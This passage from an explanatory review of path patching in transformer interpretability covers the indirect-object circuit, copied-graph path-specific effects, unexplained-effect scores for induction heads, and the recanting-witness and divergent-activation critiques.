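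The same table gives the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62. This doesn't match the main text, which says that the circuit retains 87% of the full model's logit difference, or about 3.10. On either figure, removing the S-inhibition heads reduces the logit difference more than removing any other class. Removing the name movers reduces it surprisingly little because of the backup heads, which Wang and colleagues noticed only when they knocked out all three name movers in the full model and the logit difference fell by just 5%.

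A good score for the whole circuit does not confirm each connection in it. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, and it scored within 0.1 of the full model. These knockouts also let the remaining heads influence one another through any connection, including ones the search never found.

Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, ran a stricter test that kept only the connections in the circuit diagram, allowing each to pass through MLPs. Every other path carried activations from a sentence with random names. The logit difference fell to 1.85 on average, about 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. He also used random sentences instead of averages, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the missing connections. But the result suggests that the 87% depends partly on paths outside the diagram.

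### Several receivers at once

Wang and colleagues patched the queries of all the name movers together, which saves time and gives one score per sender. The score can leave out paths, however, if one receiver feeds another. Suppose a sender H has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Receiver r1 copies H, receiver r2 adds H and r1, and the output adds r1 and r2. The clean output is 3, and each of three paths contributes 1:

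- H → r1 → output
- H → r2 → output
- H → r1 → r2 → output

Patching r1 alone gives an effect of 2, because r2 is recomputed afterwards and receives the change in r1. Patching r2 alone gives 1. Patching both gives only 2, although the full effect of H is 3 and the network has no interactions. The third pass saves an input of 1 for r2, computed while r1 was frozen at its clean value. The fourth pass gives r2 that saved input even though r1 has changed, so the measured effect omits the path through both receivers.

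This error can occur with the name movers, because heads 9.6 and 9.9 write to the position where head 10.0 computes its query. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that path patching ignores interactions between heads of the same class, which is why they patched whole outputs when they studied the information carried by the S-inhibition heads.

Joint patching can also hide effects that cancel. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values, but seem to work against it through those heads' keys. Patching the keys and values together would show only the net effect. But if two receivers act as a logical OR, only joint patching reveals the connection. Comparing the results of separate and joint patching is therefore worthwhile.

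### Later uses and variants

Researchers have since applied the same backward search to other tasks and larger models. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used it on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. They first reproduced the indirect object circuit in this model, then studied a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one.

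Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 accounted for 28% and 13% of the logit difference on coloured objects and also acted as name movers in the other task. The main change was in the heads that feed the movers' queries. The search found three heads that attend to the object in the question, in place of the S-inhibition heads. The overlap figure depends on the 2% threshold, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

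They followed Wang and colleagues in recomputing the MLPs, but chose different corrupted prompts. In the indirect object task, they changed only who gives the object, which makes the other name the correct answer. The sender's and receiver's activations on the original and corrupted prompts then differ only in information about which name is repeated, whereas using three new names also changes every name that a head might copy.

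Their description of the third pass also differs slightly from the original in that it leaves all the receivers unfrozen. If this includes the receivers' outputs, a change in r1 reaches r2 in the example above, and the joint effect is 3 rather than 2. They tried different subsets of five mover heads as receivers and saw no difference, so the choice may not have mattered much in their case. But the queries of head 19.1, a negative mover, depended on a mostly separate set of heads, which would have been hard to see if those queries had been pooled with the other movers' queries.

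Merullo and colleagues also tested the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads by changing where heads attend in GPT-2 Medium. The model answered only 49.6% of the coloured-object questions correctly, and its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Forcing these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%. Forcing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%. The movers also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the indirect object circuit predicts. This is evidence for the connection but not a practical repair, because the intervention requires knowing the wrong answers.

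For a task that involves comparing years, where MLPs perform most of the computation, MLPs were also used as senders and receivers. Using only attention heads would have been a poor choice, because the MLPs would then be recomputed as part of the route and their individual effects would not be measured.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) used path patching for one step of their study of syllogisms, *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*. GPT-2 Medium had to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", and the corrupted prompt replaced the second B with a new letter. Activation patching identified head 11.10, which lowers the logit of B. Path patching then showed that this head depends on heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2. All four also appear in Merullo and colleagues' circuit for comparing years, which fits their general role as induction heads.

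Kim and colleagues used denoising to find head 11.10 and noising to trace its inputs, so a helpful component has a positive score in the first experiment and a negative score in the second. They report freezing "non-targeted activations" but do not specify whether these include MLPs, so the connections they measured may cover the residual stream alone or also every route through the intervening MLPs.

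The same ambiguity matters more in arithmetic. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, studied LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They compared prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions that replaced "plus" with an irrelevant word. They always used the output as the receiver, so they did not continue the search backward from the heads they found. Fewer than 5% of heads had a marked effect, and corrupting head 12.22 lowered the correct answer's logit by 14.0%.

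Zhang and colleagues' printed algorithm freezes every node except the sender, including the MLPs. Their appendix instead freezes only the other heads and lets the effect pass through MLPs. They report that heads in layers 12 to 17 gather the numbers and the operator, and that later MLPs compute the answer. If so, the printed algorithm would block the paths through which these heads mostly affect the answer, and the two versions could rank the heads quite differently.

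Another problem is that their measure is the percentage change in a single logit. Adding the same amount to every logit would alter this percentage without changing the model's predictions, so their 5% cutoff for a key head has no fixed meaning across models. Using the logit difference reduces this problem because anything added to both answers' logits cancels out. However, knockouts independently support their selection of heads. Removing the top-ranked heads cut accuracy by around 70%, while removing randomly chosen heads changed it by less than about 2%.

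## A separate copy of the input for every path

The sender-receiver form of path patching handles one segment of a path at a time, and it can miss paths when one receiver feeds another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. A researcher claims that certain paths are important for a behaviour and all others are unimportant, then feeds the clean prompt to the important paths and the corrupted prompt to the rest. If she is right, the output should barely differ from that of a clean run.

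An ordinary run cannot give each path its own input because paths share components. A head has one output at each position, and every later component that reads it receives the same vector, so the head cannot send clean information to one component and corrupted information to another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore rewrite the network as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input. They call this operation "Treeify", and we can call the result a copied graph.

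### Building the copied graph

In the small network from the first section, s = x + f0(x) is the residual stream after the first layer, f1 squares s, and the output is s + f1(s). Copying takes two steps:

1. Both f1 and the final sum read s. Make a second copy of s, along with everything needed to compute it, and give each reader its own.
2. Each copy of s depends on x directly and through f0. Give each of these routes its own x.

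No component now has more than one reader, so the copying stops. Copying x first would have led to the same result. With the four inputs numbered in an arbitrary order, the output is

Y = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

Each input now begins exactly one path. The input x0 goes straight to the output, x1 passes through f0, x2 passes through f1, and x3 passes through f0 and then f1. The formula gives the original network's output if all four inputs have the same value, and otherwise gives the output of a run in which different paths receive different prompts.

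Since f0 doubles its input and f1 squares its own, the formula becomes (2·x3 + x2)² + 2·x1 + x0. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, as before.

| Paths with the corrupted input | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Direct path | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Through f0 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Through f1 only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
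| Through f0, then f1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Both paths through f0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Both paths through f1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Corrupting only x3 requires f0 to have two values in the same run, 2 for the final sum and 0 for f1. Corrupting both paths through a component is the same as noising that component, so the losses of 10 and 9 match the earlier results for f0 and f1.

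The losses for the four single paths add up to 16, although the total effect is 12. The inputs x2 and x3 are combined before squaring, so corrupting them separately causes losses of 5 and 8 points, but corrupting them together causes a loss of 9. Researchers therefore can't measure the importance of a set of paths by adding the paths' individual scores, and have to test the set as a whole. Testing the whole set also corrects the error with two receivers in the previous section, because corrupting all three paths in a copied graph gives the full effect of 3.

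*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) gives an example that requires patching a set of paths. GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a plausible end year, and in the corrupted prompts the start year ends in 01. To measure how much the attention in layer 10 contributes through the MLP of the same layer, the researchers patched two paths at once. One goes from that MLP directly to the logits, and the other goes through MLP 11 first. The attention layer still sends clean information along its other routes, such as the direct one to the logits. A copied graph can represent any set of paths, including sets that no choice of edges can isolate.

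### Why the result is a path-specific effect

The second section gave a recursive rule for computing the outcome when the treatment changes along a set of paths π. The rule works backward from the outcome and evaluates each cause separately for the paths that remain. In a deterministic network, the copied graph performs the same computation because each copy of a component feeds into only one node, so only one path leads from it to the output.

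1. A copy of the input begins exactly one path. It has the changed value if that path belongs to π and the reference value otherwise. The recursion gives the treatment the same value when it reaches the start of that path.
2. Consider a copy of any other component, and suppose the copies it reads already have the values that the recursion gives them. The copy applies the original component's function to these values, and the recursion does the same, so the two results are equal.
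3. Repeating step 2 from the inputs to the output shows that the copied graph's output is the nested counterfactual for π.

If no path in π passes through a copy, all the inputs that feed that copy have the reference value. The copy then has the same value as in an ordinary reference run, as the recursion requires.

The argument depends on the network being deterministic. In the models that Pearl considers, a variable also depends on random disturbances, and all its copies would have to share them. Drawing new disturbances for each copy would instead give the effect that Gong and Zhu define. The issue does not arise in a trained network that computes the same output every time it receives the same prompt.

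Pearl's own definition selects edges, as in the second section. For the path through f0 and then f1, it gives

Y = f1(f0(new) + reference) + f0(reference) + reference,

which is the formula for the copied graph with the new value in x3 and the reference value everywhere else.

The two papers use opposite names for the paths that change. Pearl changes the input along the selected paths to measure their effect, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues change it along the paths they consider unimportant and hope to find no effect.

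| Pearl | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Reference value | Clean prompt |
| New value | Corrupted prompt |
| Selected paths | Unimportant paths |
| Unselected paths | Important paths |

To measure the path-specific effect along x3, a researcher therefore has to declare x3 unimportant and the other three paths important. A researcher who takes "selected" to mean "important" would instead measure the effect along the other three paths.

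Pearl defines the path-specific effect as the difference between the patched output and the output under the reference input, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that it equals the patched output itself. When only x3 is corrupted, the patched output is 4 and the reference output is 12, so the effect by Pearl's definition is 4 − 12 = −8, or a noising effect of 8.

A single patched run also gives a denoising effect. Suppose x2 is the only important path, so it alone has the clean input. The output is 1. This is 11 less than in the clean run, so the noising effect of the other three paths is 11. It is also 1 more than in the corrupted run, so the denoising effect of x2 is 1. These two effects always add up to the total effect, as in Pearl's theorem about direct and indirect effects. But the denoising effect of x2 differs from its own noising effect, which is 5 in the table.

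### One corrupted prompt for all unimportant paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same corrupted prompt for all unimportant paths, although each path could receive a different one. One reason is that dividing an unimportant component into parts should not make it important. Researchers often divide components into parts that add up to the original, such as an attention layer into heads, or an activation into its projection onto a subspace and the remainder.

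Suppose x is always 1 or −1 and a component computes x². Its value is always 1, so it cannot affect the behaviour. Now suppose we rewrite it as the sum of two parts, x² + x and −x. If both parts receive the same corrupted input, they still add up to 1. If the first part receives 1 and the second receives −1, the sum is 3, which the original component never outputs.

The same problem arises when several heads do the same job and a later component averages their outputs. With one corrupted prompt, the average is a value the prompt would normally produce. With three prompts, the average mixes three values and may be unlike anything later components normally receive.

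Using one prompt also allows paths that cancel to count as unimportant. Suppose f0(x) is approximately −x, perhaps because the layer has learned to erase information from the residual stream. The sum x + f0(x) is then close to zero for every prompt, so corrupting either path alone changes the output, but corrupting both with the same prompt does not. Ignoring both paths is reasonable for predicting the network's behaviour on these prompts. A description of the mechanism should include both, because the network does perform the erasure, and the erasure may fail on other prompts.

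A shared prompt also saves computation. When x2 is the only important path, the output is

f1(f0(corrupted) + clean) + f0(corrupted) + corrupted.

The term f0(corrupted) appears twice, but the software computes it once and stores it. With two different corrupted prompts, the software would have to compute two values.

The same caching makes the method practical for larger networks. GPT-2 small has almost 10^17 routes, so its copied graph is too large to build. But copies of a component have equal values whenever the inputs that feed them have the same arrangement of clean and corrupted prompts, so the software can keep the original graph and store only the distinct values each component needs.

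If a researcher chooses which edges carry the change, no component needs more than two values. A copy has the changed value if all the edges between it and the output are selected, and its reference value otherwise. To test whether every path through a single head is unimportant, a researcher runs the model once on the corrupted prompt to get the head's output, then once on the clean prompt with that output inserted. More complicated sets of paths can require more than two values. *Observable Propagation* (2023) scores single paths, also without building the tree.

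### Average unexplained effect

A claim about important paths is rarely exactly right, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how far the patched output is from the clean one. Let δ be a measure of the difference between two outputs. The average unexplained effect (AUE) is

AUE = average of δ(clean output, patched output) over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.

The average total effect (ATE) uses the fully corrupted output instead of the patched one, so it equals the AUE of the claim that no path is important. The proportion explained is then

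1 − AUE / ATE.

When δ is the absolute difference, treating x1 as unimportant in the small network explains 1 − 2/12, or 83%, while treating x3 as unimportant explains 33%.

The proportion explained can be negative, because restoring only one of two opposing paths can move the output much further from its clean value than restoring neither. Suppose the output is x + f0(x) with f0(x) = −0.9x, where x is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The clean output is then 0.1 and the corrupted output is 0. To test the hypothesis that only the direct path matters, we keep x at 1 and set f0 to its corrupted value of 0, which gives an output of 1. The unexplained effect is 0.9 and the total effect is 0.1, so the proportion explained is −800%.

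For language models, δ can be the KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens, or the absolute difference in loss, where the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. With the loss difference, paths that only move probability between wrong tokens count as unimportant, so it is easier to find a small set of paths. But using the loss difference can inflate the score. If the model is usually right and confident, corrupting its prompt produces a very large loss, and even a poor claim explains almost 100% of the change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing instead by the loss of a uniform guess or of a guess based on how common each answer is.

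AUE takes the size of the difference for each pair before averaging, so errors in opposite directions both count. Averaging the losses first and then comparing them can instead remove behaviour that the researcher isn't studying. For example, she may want to find the paths that carry facts about animals' sizes, but questions about which of two animals is bigger also activate paths that favour common words. If she adds the same questions with "smaller", the contributions from the paths that favour common words cancel in the average.

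But real errors can cancel in the same way. If patching raises the loss by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average loss stays the same even though every prediction changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend measures in which errors cannot cancel.

### Testing an explanation of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had explained as the work of two cooperating heads. In the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" because "N" was followed by "athan" earlier. According to the simplest explanation:

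1. At the position of "athan", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to "N" and records that "N" came before.
2. At the final "N", an induction head in a later layer has a query that matches this record, so it attends to "athan".
3. The induction head copies "athan" to the output.

The test of this explanation used a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Unusually, the model adds positional information to the queries and keys but not to the values, so this information never enters the residual stream. Attention patterns indicated that head 0.0 was the previous-token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads.

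The clean prompts were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts that were not in the training data, and the corrupted prompts were other texts drawn at random from the same set. The measure was the absolute change in loss at each token. The baseline corrupted every path through the two induction heads and left all other paths clean, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. A score of 0% means a claim is no better than ignoring these heads, and 100% means the loss is unchanged at every token.

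They split the initial explanation into one claim for each input to the induction heads. The value depends only on the token at the position the head attends to, the query depends only on the current token, and the key depends only on the previous-token head. The first two claims exclude every path through the first layer's heads. The third allows paths through the previous-token head from the current token or any earlier one. In a short example sentence, the three claims kept only 15 paths.

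| Version | Value | Query | Key | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With each token's own position in the first layer | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With three recent tokens for queries and keys | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| With the repeated-token heuristic | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The scores for single inputs appear to come from runs that left the other two inputs clean. Each individual claim explains about half of the effect or more, but the combined claim explains only 28.2%. An induction head has to find the right token and then copy it, so errors in one input can spoil the result even when the other two inputs are fine.

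For the first refinement, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that several first-layer heads attend partly to the current position. Such a head adds a transformed version of the current token to the residual stream, and an induction head could have learned to read it. They therefore added paths that run from the current token through each of the eight first-layer heads to the queries, and corresponding paths for the values. To test the queries, they used a prompt with the last token from the clean text and every other token from the corrupted text.

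The keys improved very little. Their refinement added paths from the preceding token through all eight heads but removed paths from earlier tokens, which suggested that those earlier tokens matter. Head 0.6, for instance, attends to several recent tokens. The model could therefore be matching longer sequences, with two or three matching tokens in a row being stronger evidence than one. Allowing three tokens, the shortest window that worked well, raised the score for queries and keys together from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the combined score to 55.2%.

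To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual texts. They kept one clean text fixed, averaged over corrupted texts, and recorded at each token whether patching raised or lowered the loss. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model did worse on repeated names such as "Newport". They proposed that head 1.5 also follows a simpler heuristic, "parroting", in which any earlier token is more likely to appear again, whatever came before it.

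The same article shows why they counted both increases and decreases in loss. After seeing "Newport Folk", the original model predicts "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the text continues with "Jazz". The patched model is worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" is lower. If the signed changes were averaged, this failure would make the explanation look better.

To check for parroting, they compared tokens for which induction is often helpful with uncommon tokens that had already appeared in the text. The claim explained about 76% of the effect for the first group (0.219 out of 0.907 was unexplained) and 46% for the second (0.777 out of 1.444), which supports the proposal. But for all tokens, the same table gives an unexplained effect of 0.244 out of 0.432. This baseline differs from the earlier 0.702, and the share explained, about 44%, differs from the score of 55.2%. The paper does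 not explain these differences, although the table may cover only head 1.5.

Parroting requires head 1.5 to recognize a token regardless of what preceded it. The researchers therefore added the paths from that token to the head's key, both directly and through the first layer, and the score rose to 73.5%. More than a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and each refinement that added paths also made the explanation less specific. But the experiment is good evidence that the simplest explanation doesn't fully account for these heads. Later research has also divided induction heads by function. Bau Lab's *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy word meanings.

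### Comparison with causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a more general test, in which a hypothesis also specifies what each important component represents. It replaces even an important activation with one from another prompt, provided the two prompts have the same value for the feature the component supposedly represents. Path patching leaves important paths clean, so it needs only two prompts per run and tests where information travels but not what it represents. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) includes both methods in one theoretical framework. However, *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (2023) shows that causal scrubbing and similar tests can differ in which hypotheses they accept.

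*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports Redwood Research's earlier tests of induction heads in what appears to be the same model. The simplest explanation recovered 35% of the loss, and refined versions recovered between 62% and 91%. These scores are not directly comparable with those from path patching, because they use average loss, which allows errors to cancel, and cover only text positions where the current token is one for which induction tends to help. According to the post, including all tokens lowers the scores.

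The refinements in the two studies overlap. Both include first-layer outputs that depend on the current position, and both need a window of three tokens. The last large gain in the causal scrubbing study came from first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, not from parroting. Parroting may have mattered less on text selected for induction.

### Limits of the score

A low unexplained effect shows that a set of paths is sufficient to maintain the behaviour, but the set may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with identical components whose majority determines the output. If there are five, any three explain 100% of the effect, because they form a majority even when the others receive the corrupted prompt. The set of three still leaves out two components with the same function. Any two explain 0%, because the other three determine the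 output. Something similar can happen in a real network when several correlated heuristics push the output toward a limit. A few may be enough to reach it, so adding the rest hardly improves the score.

The score also applies only to the prompts in the test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this in GPT-2 small with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen. GPT-2 tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, and it assigns a total probability of 88.1% to numbers. Replacing the number with another one along all paths through head 5.6 leaves this probability at 88.0%, while adding random noise to the head's input lowers it to 82.5%. For head 6.1, the figures are 88.3% and 83.9%. These heads may help detect that the preceding token is a number, which remains true when one number replaces another. They are therefore unimportant for choosing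 between numbers but may be important for producing a number.

Even on the right distribution, a small sample can miss rare prompts on which the explanation fails badly. An average can also hide such failures, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum unexplained effect when rare errors matter. A perfect score on a sample would not prove the claim, because proof would require testing every possible input.

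It is also unclear how high a score needs to be. A few months after Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, one of the researchers behind the method commented that he no longer knew how to interpret percentages such as 20% or 50%. He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest the same task for future work but do not test whether explanations with a lower unexplained effect are more useful for it.

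## What a recanting witness means inside a transformer

Path patching routinely creates the conflict behind the recanting witness theorem, in which one variable, here the residual stream before a head, has two values in a single run. The residual stream entering a layer feeds every attention head in it and also continues past them to later layers. When a researcher replaces one head's output with its output from a corrupted run, in an otherwise clean run, the head behaves as if it had read the corrupted stream, while everything that bypasses it carries the clean one.

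Which variable counts as the recanting witness depends on how we draw the graph, though the patched output is the same either way. If the residual stream at each depth is a node, every path from a token starts at that token's embedding, so the embedding is a recanting witness for any selection that includes some of those paths and leaves out others. If only heads and MLPs are nodes, as in the first section, the prompt has an arrow to each of them. A head in a later layer then has many recanting witnesses, because the earlier components that feed it also feed other components. A first-layer head has none, because every path through it starts with the arrow from the prompt to that head.

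### The claim against patching scores

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue that skip connections guarantee a recanting witness for every mediator, so standard experiments cannot recover the effect along the target path. They therefore suspect that noising does not isolate what a component contributes.

The paper's own first proposition weakens this argument. The paper writes the output as Φ(r, h), where h is a head's output and r is everything that reaches the same point without passing through the head (the incoming stream and the other heads in the layer). If r and h are the clean values and r′ and h′ are the corrupted ones, denoising computes Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′). The paper proves that this difference is exactly the path-specific effect through the head when r keeps its corrupted value. Three forward passes are enough to compute it, even when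 there is a recanting witness.

Noising computes Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′), which they show is the denoising effect plus an interaction. They conclude that only denoising gives the "pure" effect, but this depends on which prompt serves as the baseline. If we exchange the two prompts in their proof, the noising effect becomes, apart from its sign, the path-specific effect through the head with the bypass at its clean value. The noising and denoising effects are both path-specific and differ only in their reference state.

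The recanting witness doesn't cause the gap between them either. In the small network from the first section, only f0 can be a recanting witness, because it feeds both f1 and the final sum.

| Path | Recanting witness | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 1 | 1 |
| Through f1 only | None | 5 | 1 |
| Through f0 only | f0 | 2 | 2 |
| Through f0, then f1 | f0 | 8 | 4 |

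A recanting witness is neither necessary nor sufficient for the two effects to differ. They differ only for the two paths through f1, where x and f0 interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues are right that a patching score depends on more than the component itself, but the reason is this interaction.

### Two values from one prompt pair

The theorem applies when each individual receives only one treatment. Robins and colleagues describe an experiment that would get around this limit. Researchers would give a person one treatment and record the mediator, then give the same person the other treatment and set the mediator to the recorded value. This is rarely possible in medicine, but activation patching does it with a pair of prompts, since a model with fixed weights is unchanged by the first run.

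The coin models show what this adds. Suppose we could rerun each individual with the same coin. We could then measure the path A → W → M → Y in three steps:

1. Run treatment 1 and record W.
2. Run treatment 0 with W at the recorded value, and record M.
3. Run treatment 0 with M at the value from step 2, let W take its ordinary value, and read Y.

The result is always 0 in model 1 and always 1 in model 2. No ordinary experiment can tell the models apart, but rerunning the same individual can. Robins and colleagues point out that a trial with extra arms can solve the ivermectin problem, where the obstacle is a hidden common cause, but that further interventions on the graph's variables cannot overcome a recanting witness.

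Rerunning also removes the need to assume independence across hypothetical worlds. Without such an assumption, medical data give only a range for the natural direct effect. If the mediator and the outcome are binary and every probability in Robins and colleagues' formula is one half, the range runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Rerunning a network gives one number for each prompt pair, and researchers can average these numbers regardless of how the two runs are correlated.

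For a natural effect, the inserted value has to come from a prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that no input produces the averages that Wang and colleagues inserted in their knockouts, so these knockouts do not define a natural effect in either direction.

### One effect for each reference state

A researcher can compute a path-specific effect exactly and still find that another researcher has computed a different one. In the copied graph of the small network, the path through f0 and then f1 starts at its own input, x3. The other three inputs can each be clean or corrupted, which gives eight possible backgrounds. Changing x3 from 0 to 1 raises the output by

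(2 + x2)² − x2² = 4 + 4·x2.

The effect is therefore 8 if x2 is clean and 4 if it is corrupted, whatever the other two inputs are. In a larger network, the effect could be different for every background.

A path's effect can even change sign depending on which treatment the other paths carry, and neither answer is more correct than the other. In the second coin model, switching the path A → W → M → Y to treatment 1 raises Y from 0 to 1 if the other paths carry treatment 0, but lowers Y from 1 to 0 if they carry treatment 1.

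In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues show how much the score of a group of heads in GPT-2 small depends on the state of the other components. When they noised each group alone on indirect object identification, the name movers scored 0.14, because their backups compensate when they fail, and the backups scored 0.74. They then held some later components at their clean values to prevent them from compensating, and averaged over many random choices of which heads to patch and which components to hold. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

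They call the held components "witnesses", a term from the study of actual causality that is unrelated to recanting witnesses. In a standard example, a stone breaks a bottle just before a second stone would have. The first stone makes a difference only if we hold fixed that the second one misses. In a network, holding a component fixed blocks the paths through it, so the two sets of scores measure the effects of different paths, and the second is not simply a more accurate version of the first.

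### Whether a mixed run describes the model

Philosophers and statisticians disagreed about nested counterfactuals long before anyone patched a transformer. Robins and colleagues hold that a counterfactual is well defined only if some intervention could bring it about, a principle known as "no causation without manipulation". On the opposing view, which they associate with Pearl, it is enough to know how each variable responds to its causes, because we can then work out the outcome for any combination of values, including combinations nobody can produce. They quote one of Pearl's examples, a court opinion on employment discrimination, where the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Nobody can run that experiment, but the question makes sense and courts have to answer it.

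A neural network satisfies both sides because its functions are all known and the experimenter can carry out the intervention. The separate parts of a split treatment may not exist in reality, but software can send one version of a head's output to an MLP and another to the final layer, even if the head is a recanting witness. A nicotine-free cigarette could not do this. Its closest counterpart in a transformer is a prompt with one feature changed. Every activation then comes from a real prompt, but the experiment cannot separate routes that split later in the network.

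Both sides can therefore accept a path-specific effect as a fact about the network under an edited computation. It is less clear what the effect implies about the unedited computation, because there may be no prompt that produces the mixed state. In the small network, noising f0 leaves the stream s at 1. An ordinary input of x = 1/3 also gives s = 1, and the output is 2 in both cases. So if x can be any number, the edit gives the second layer a value it could also receive from an ordinary input. But if x must be a whole number, s is always a multiple of 3 in the unedited network, so the second layer receives 1 only because of the edit.

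If we corrupt only the path through f0 and then f1, f1 reads a stream of 1 and outputs 1, while the final sum reads a stream of 3. No input produces this pair in an ordinary run, because f1 always equals s². An unusual combination is grounds for objection if it triggers a computation that never happens on real prompts. Being unusual is not enough, because every controlled experiment separates causes by breaking some normal dependency.

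### Activations outside their usual range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call activations divergent if they lie outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. They prove that mixing coordinates from natural activations eventually produces divergent ones. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Only a box aligned with the axes contains every such mixture of its own points.

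The same reasoning applies to a run that combines one head's output from one prompt with the rest of the residual stream from another. Unless every possible head output can occur with every possible value of the rest of the stream, some runs will combine values that can't occur together, though their sum may still be an ordinary residual stream.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three methods: adding the mean difference between two classes of activations, reconstructing activations from a learned set of features, and Boundless DAS, which learns which directions to swap between prompts. All three produced activations that diverged from natural ones more than natural activations diverged from each other. They did not test path patching, and they caution that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method.

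Divergence is harmless to a claim about a model's behaviour if it has no effect on the later layers. For example, if W is the next weight matrix and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. But a change can alter the layers in between without changing the output. Claims based on path patching are about those layers, so an unchanged output is only weak evidence that the divergence is harmless to them.

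The more serious problem is what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but active under the intervention. Path patching could easily activate one. Suppose a head h always copies x, and a later neuron computes max(0, x − h). The neuron outputs 0 on every prompt. If we corrupt h from 1 to 0 but keep x at 1, the neuron outputs 1, so the measured effect of h includes a contribution that never occurs on natural inputs.

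In Grant and colleagues' example, adding a mean difference makes the network classify two class-B activations as class A. One changes class only because of a neuron that never fires on natural inputs, and the other because of a neuron that also fires for genuine members of class A. They suggest moving the altered activation back into the natural range, and report that this removes the spurious effect. By their numbers, it also removes the legitimate effect, because both activations become the average of the class-A examples, which the network does not classify as A. The check can therefore reject valid evidence too.

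A divergent activation may also change behaviour only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network still predicts A until a context signal passes 0.75, and then predicts C. Without the intervention, no signal below 1 could produce C. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the divergence and repeating the intervention in several contexts. They also reduce divergence in Boundless DAS by penalizing it during training. Path patching involves no training, and the two prompts determine the inserted value, so the nearest equivalent is to choose more similar prompts.

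Grant and colleagues' harmful cases are all synthetic, so it is unclear how often hidden pathways distort results in real language models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives reassuring figures for three kinds of intervention, including patching, on Google's Gemma 3. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths changed by at most 10%, which is about as much as natural activations varied in length. However, 95% of natural pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.997 or higher, so an activation with a similarity above 0.99 could still be outside the usual range.

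A better argument against general disruption, from the same study, is that the shifts were similar at different token positions but the interventions changed the model's behaviour at only one. This still doesn't exclude a hidden pathway at that position. The neuron that computes x − h could respond to a change too small to show up in the length or direction of a long vector.

Automatic checks have their own problems. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) fits a Gaussian to each component's ordinary activations and flags a patched value if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which adjusts for the spread in each direction, exceeds 2. In a Gaussian with d dimensions, the square of this distance averages d, so unless the library rescales it, the threshold would flag nearly every natural activation of a 64-dimensional head. The library then labels a flagged value harmful if its effect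 is at least 10% of the original difference, but a genuine effect can be that large.

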